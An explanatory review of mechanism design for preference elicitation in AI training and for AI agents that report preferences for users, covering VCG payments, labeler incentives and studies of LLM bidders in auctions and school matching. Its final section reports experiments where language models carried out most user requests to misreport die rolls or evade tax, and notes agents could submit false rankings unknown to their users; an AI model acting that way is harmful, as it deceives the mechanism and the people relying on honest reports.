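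A further simulation had three groups, with four people who cared about helpfulness, five who cared about harmlessness and three who cared about humour. When the helpfulness group reported its size honestly, the model was worth 1.05 to the group, which paid 0.62. When the group claimed to be twice its size, the model was worth 3.54 to it, but it paid 5.37. The total value to all the groups, after subtracting the penalty, fell from 6.94 to 4.68.

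Small lies hurt the liar far less. In 100,000 randomly generated cases, the smallest lie tested raised a group's value by about 0.001 on average, but left the group about 0.00001 worse off after the payment. A manager who thought a slight exaggeration might help would lose almost nothing by trying it.

The researchers chose all these lies and calculated their effects. No manager had to decide what to report or pay a bill, so the tests confirm that the formula works but not that people would understand it. Many people misreport even in second-price auctions, where the payment is much simpler.

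### The cost of extra training

To calculate a group's payment, the provider has to know what model it would have trained without that group. With ten groups, this means ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

Developers usually save copies of a model during training. The provider could search these copies for the one that would have suited the other groups best, which needs no extra training. But a group's report affects which copies exist, so the group might occasionally gain by lying. Sun and colleagues think such a lie would be hard to find in practice.

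The provider could instead do the extra runs but stop them early. Honesty remains best, since a group has no influence over the run that leaves it out. But the finished model may serve the other groups better than that partly trained one. The formula then gives a negative payment, meaning the provider owes money to the group that was left out.

### Learning values from comparisons

Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, ask people to compare pairs of options rather than score every possible answer, which few people could do. Their main example is an electricity grid that needs households to change their heating or cooling at busy times. A household may not know what the discomfort costs it in dollars, but it can say which of two changes it would prefer.

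The mechanism estimates each household's costs from its own comparisons, much as RLHF fits a reward model, and picks the pairs that will reveal most. It then finds the cheapest way to get the required change and pays each household according to VCG. With *K* comparisons per household and *d* features, the most a household can gain by lying is, with high probability, roughly proportional to

*d / √K.*

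An honest household can lose at most the same amount by taking part. The gap between the total cost and its minimum shrinks at the same rate, whereas the Pessimistic Median algorithm can choose badly no matter how many comparisons people make.

Landolt and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulated electricity market with invented costs. After 1,000 comparisons, a household that overstated its costs could gain up to $0.22 if the grid paid each household its estimated costs, but at most $0.03 under VCG payments. These amounts are small, but 1,000 comparisons is a lot to ask of a household. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG payments may not balance the budget.

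### Labelers who may be careless

A labeler who does not care how the model turns out has no reason to lie, but also no reason to read the answers. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) models labelers who choose both how hard to work and whether to be truthful. It proposes a payment scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but does not yet prove that the scheme rewards both effort and truthfulness.

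A simpler approach is to hide some questions with known answers among the rest and pay a bonus to labelers who do well on them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this becomes less effective when labelers adjust their effort to the test. As the number of hidden questions, *n*, grows, the test becomes more accurate, and labelers can ease off until they are only just good enough to pass. The role of luck in who gets the bonus then shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(*n* log *n*). It would shrink exponentially with *n* if a labeler's effort were fixed and comfortably above the pass mark.

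In an experiment with 90 paid workers, Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of hidden question. One kind stated which answer to select. The other looked like the rest of the task but had a clear answer, according to a reward model. Workers who got every hidden question right were also more accurate on the other questions, and the difference was larger with the second kind. This is good evidence that hidden questions can identify careless workers. They would not identify a labeler with an agenda, who could answer the clear questions correctly and lie about the contested ones.

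Developers can also check a labeler's answers against other labelers' answers. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay each person for every pair of items that the person ranks the same way as a randomly chosen peer. This form of peer prediction rewards honesty if everyone is judging the same underlying quality with some error, because a peer is then more likely to agree than disagree with a labeler's view of any two answers. It can fail when people want different things. In the Pell Grant example, 58 per cent of labels favoured leaving the information out. A low-income student who wanted it included, and who earned $1 for matching a random label, would expect 42 cents from an honest answer and 58 cents from a false one.

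### More weight for accurate labelers

Some workers may want influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study platforms that ask people about things like traffic and later learn the truth. Each worker reports a probability *r* that, say, a road is congested. The platform averages the reports by weight, and once it knows whether the road was congested (*p* = 1) or not (*p* = 0), it sets

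*new weight = old weight × [1 − α(r − p)²],*

where *α* is a small positive number. A worker who thinks congestion is 70 per cent likely expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1, so exaggerating costs her weight.

Hao and Duan proved that honesty gives a worker the highest expected weight. However, a worker's influence depends on her share of the total weight, which she could sometimes increase slightly by misreporting. If workers are honest, the platform's average error approaches that of the best single worker over time. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had more than 90 per cent of the weight after 500 rounds. The method also beat several others when Hao and Duan used it to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to detect whether WiFi channels were busy.

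All this requires the platform to eventually learn the truth, but nobody will ever discover whether a cautious answer was better than a lively one. A platform could use the majority view instead, but Hao and Duan show that workers then gain by siding with the majority.

### Who could use these schemes

Firms that buy a shared model could use the payments most easily, because they are few enough to make the extra training runs practical and can put a price on what the model does for them. A provider could also check their claimed sizes against staff records. But departments of one company would be paying with the company's money, so the charges would deter lying only if managers cared about their budgets. Two departments that wanted the same thing could also agree to exaggerate together, as Ben and Cy could in the earlier vote.

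The guarantee also assumes that every group values a unit of payment as much as a unit of score. If legal had a large budget and minded the charge only half as much, it would lie, because lying would still gain it 0.12 while the extra 0.17 it paid would feel like 0.09.

Labelers work for money, so a developer can offer them bonuses but can hardly charge them for influence over the model. Bonuses make sense for questions with clear or checkable answers. On questions about values, a bonus for agreement could teach labelers with minority views to hide them. A flat fee would be safer, though it doesn't encourage effort.

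Charging the public for influence would be hardest to justify. Richer users could afford more influence, which is the usual objection to VCG payments, and they would have more reason to exaggerate because the charge would matter less to them. Calculating the charges would also take one extra training run per user, which would be impossible for a model with millions of users. A developer could charge a few large associations instead, but their leaders might not report what their members want.

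## 2025–2026: software agents that report preferences for people

A software agent that reports for one person is a go-between, like an association that reports for its members. Ana tells the agent in ordinary language what she wants, and the agent turns her description into the ranking or bids that a mechanism requires. It does the same job as the proxy in the proof of the revelation principle, but it has to be built in practice.

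An agent can spare Ana tedious work, since an auction of only six items has 63 combinations to value. It can also protect her from misunderstanding the rules. A well-built agent will rank schools honestly under deferred acceptance even if she suspects a trap. But an agent does not remove any reason she has to mislead other people. If the flatmates' assistant averages their answers, Cara can still send it a false report, either by telling her agent that she wants 30 degrees or by telling her agent the truth and letting it answer 30 for her.

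### Agents that question bidders

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) presents agents for auctions in which people bid on combinations of items. Each agent sends the auctioneer a list of combinations with a value for each. The auctioneer values an unlisted combination at the same amount as the best listed one it contains, then finds the allocation with the highest total value and sets prices to go with it. If a bidder is unhappy with the result, her agent finds out more about her preferences and updates the list, and the auctioneer calculates again.

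The agents ask bidders three kinds of question. In a value question, the agent asks what a combination of items is worth to the bidder. In a demand question, it asks whether she is happy with a combination at the current prices or would prefer another. In an open question, it asks something she can answer in her own words, such as what she plans to do with the items.

An older method uses only value and demand questions. When a bidder prefers another combination, the bidder states what it is worth, and the method then removes items one at a time to find which ones matter. It needed about ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75 per cent of the highest possible total value. Letting a language model choose the questions made little difference by itself. When the model also guessed the values of combinations it had not asked about, four exchanges were enough, and adding an open question at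 the start reduced this to two. The agents lower these guesses by a quarter to avoid bidding more than the person would pay. A hybrid version switches to the older method after ten rounds so that it eventually finds the best allocation.

No people took part in these tests. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated all 27 bidders as well as their agents. Using the same model for both may have made the bidders' values easier for the agents to guess. A Google model derived similar values from the same descriptions of the bidders, but real people may be less predictable.

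Huang and colleagues assume that bidders are honest with their agents, and leave misreporting to future work. They suggest that people may have less reason to lie in ordinary language, where it is hard to define a profitable lie. But some profitable lies are simple. In the auction as they describe it, a winner pays the full value she reported for the combination she wins. If a scooter is worth $400 to Ana and nobody else would pay more than $250, she gains by telling her agent that she can't go above $260.

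### Honesty towards one's own agent

Ana would have no reason to mislead an agent that lowered her bids for her. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, generalises this point with a version of the menu test. Ana's menu now contains every action she could get her agent to take by changing what she tells it. Honesty is best for her exactly when it gets her the best action on that menu. Otherwise, the most she can gain by lying is the difference in her payoff between the best action and the one she gets by being honest.

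Suppose an object is worth 200 to Ana in an auction where the winner pays their own bid, and her only rival is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 300. Her best bid is 100. She should report 100 if her agent bids whatever value she reports, and 200 if it works out the best bid itself. Suppose the agent's owner then adds a precaution that reduces the part of any bid above 40 to 40 per cent of its size. The agent's bid of 100 becomes 64, and Ana can get back to 100 by claiming the object is worth 380.

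Dube tested this precaution on 25 commercial models, each instructed to maximise the client's expected gain. With every one, the client could gain by overstating her value. The owner could restore honesty by having the agent choose the best bid below a fixed limit of, say, 64, but then Ana could not bid 100. The owner must either accept the incentive to misreport or rule out some bids, because if a precaution moves an honest user away from her best action but leaves that action available, some false report will get it for her.

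An agent's own taste can also give users a reason to exaggerate. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) describes an email assistant that avoids humour unless the user clearly wants it. Suppose a funny email is worth 7 to Ana and a formal one 6, and the assistant subtracts 2 from the value of any email with a joke in it. An honest report gets her the formal email, but she can get the funny one by claiming to care only about humour. However, the assistant might also be able to write a formal email with one joke, worth 9 to her, which she would get by being honest and lose by exaggerating. Exaggerating is therefore risky for a user who doesn't know everything the assistant can do.

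The usual advice about when to be honest can reverse when agents learn from repeated auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan, in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), report that users of such agents can gain by misreporting their values to them in second-price auctions but prefer to be honest in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids. A second-price auction guarantees that an honest bid is best, but a learning agent may not bid the value its user gives it, so the guarantee doesn't extend to what users tell their agents.

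### Agents under strategyproof rules

Sufficiently capable agents should report honestly under a strategyproof rule, as theory predicts. Evidence from auctions gives this prediction good support. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with people in earlier experiments, measuring the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. In second-price auctions, the error was 5.7 per cent for people, 8.7 per cent for GPT-4o, an older model, and 0.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering.

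*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) studied the mistakes of four older models. In second-price auctions, the models most often planned to bid just below the object's value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. Under deferred acceptance, they ranked between 1 and 8 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order. The average fell from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent when the instructions added that a rejection only redirects an application and never eliminates it. Prompting the models to think through the rounds or about the other participants made them do worse overall. More capable models were already so close to honest that there was little to improve.

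The models' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. When Zhu and colleagues told the models that a bid determines whether they win and not what they pay, the models' average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, but they didn't mention this point in any of their 600 written plans. A user therefore can't judge an agent's bidding just by reading its explanations.

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank places on behalf of applicants. Five applicants competed for five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences and priorities. They used five sets of preferences, described the places as jobs, high schools or nurseries, and ran each combination 100 times. For deferred acceptance and Kesten's efficiency-adjusted version, the researchers reused the instructions from Cerrone and colleagues' experiment with people.

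| Rule | Strategyproof | Honest people | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Kesten's rule | No | about 70% | 87% |
| Picking in random order | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

The first two rows compare people and agents with the same preferences. The last row is a looser comparison because its human figures come from experiments with different instructions.

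The agents did worse under top trading cycles, which is also strategyproof. Each applicant points to her favourite remaining place, and each place points to the remaining applicant with the highest priority there. Each applicant in a closed loop gets the place she points to. Those applicants and places then leave, and the process repeats with the rest.

Under top trading cycles, Gemini's agents were honest only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, generally less often than under Kesten's rule, while GPT's agents were generally more honest than under Kesten's. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have been too complicated for some agents to follow. GPT's agents also misreported more often when the places were described as jobs than when they were described as schools or nurseries.

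Some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. Their honesty may therefore come partly from training texts about such mechanisms, and may not carry over to a mechanism that few people have written about.

### Agents under manipulable rules

Capable agents might also find profitable lies that people did not use. They already do so in first-price auctions, where people tend to bid too high. Shah and colleagues report an average error of 24.8 per cent for people and 0.08 per cent for GPT-5-mini. In Dube's tests, 17 of the 25 models chose the most profitable bid for every value the client might report, allowing for rounding and an upper limit on bids.

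Agents also misreported often under Boston's old rule, and those that did tended to get better places. This is weaker evidence for the prediction, because most people misreport under that rule too. Kesten's rule is a better test, because it is hard to see which lies would help under it. Agents were more honest than people under Kesten's rule, although Hoshino and colleagues had expected them to be less honest. Few of the agents that lied gained from it, and many got a worse place.

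Hoshino and colleagues still conclude that markets for agents may need stricter guarantees of strategyproofness than markets for people. Results under Kesten's rule partly support this, because agents were less honest under that rule than under deferred acceptance, while people were more honest under it. But the agents found few lies that helped them, even though they had complete information, which should have made such lies easier to find.

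That may not last, because GPT-5.2 ran without extended reasoning in this experiment and each agent submitted its ranking without testing it first. There are only 120 ways to rank five schools, so an agent that could run code could try them all against the other applicants' reports. In a real market, it would usually have to guess those reports. A company whose agents served many families would already have many of the reports, and could also coordinate its agents' rankings. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent people from gaining by misreporting together or by using false names.

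### Asking a machine to lie

Agents might also lie because their users want them to. People often stay honest when they could gain by lying. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are as honest when a machine makes the report. Their die-roll task, similar to those in earlier experiments, had ten rolls and paid one cent per spot reported.

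When people reported die rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When they wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they chose example data to train the machine, about 50 per cent chose the honest set. When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The results were almost the same in a second experiment that let people choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to say what the lie should be.

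A dial setting is less clearly dishonest than a false report, and some participants may not have thought of it as cheating. However, changing the labels on the dial did not change the result. When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, about 25 per cent of requests were dishonest by the participants' own description. In the die-roll task, people asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines.

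Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat fully in the die-roll task and another task about evading tax, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. In the die-roll task, general reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the models. The most effective remedy was a sentence, added to the user's request, that forbade false reports of the die roll.

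These were 2023 and 2024 models, and later ones may refuse more often. But asking an agent to rank a realistic school first looks less like asking it to lie than asking it to report a false die roll does, so an agent trained to refuse dishonest requests might still comply. A parent who tells an agent to get the best school possible may never learn that it submitted a false ranking, so people's dislike of lying may do less to protect a mechanism that is only approximately strategyproof. Under a fully strategyproof rule, an agent acting alone would do best to submit the parent's honest ranking, whether the parent asked for accuracy or for the best result.
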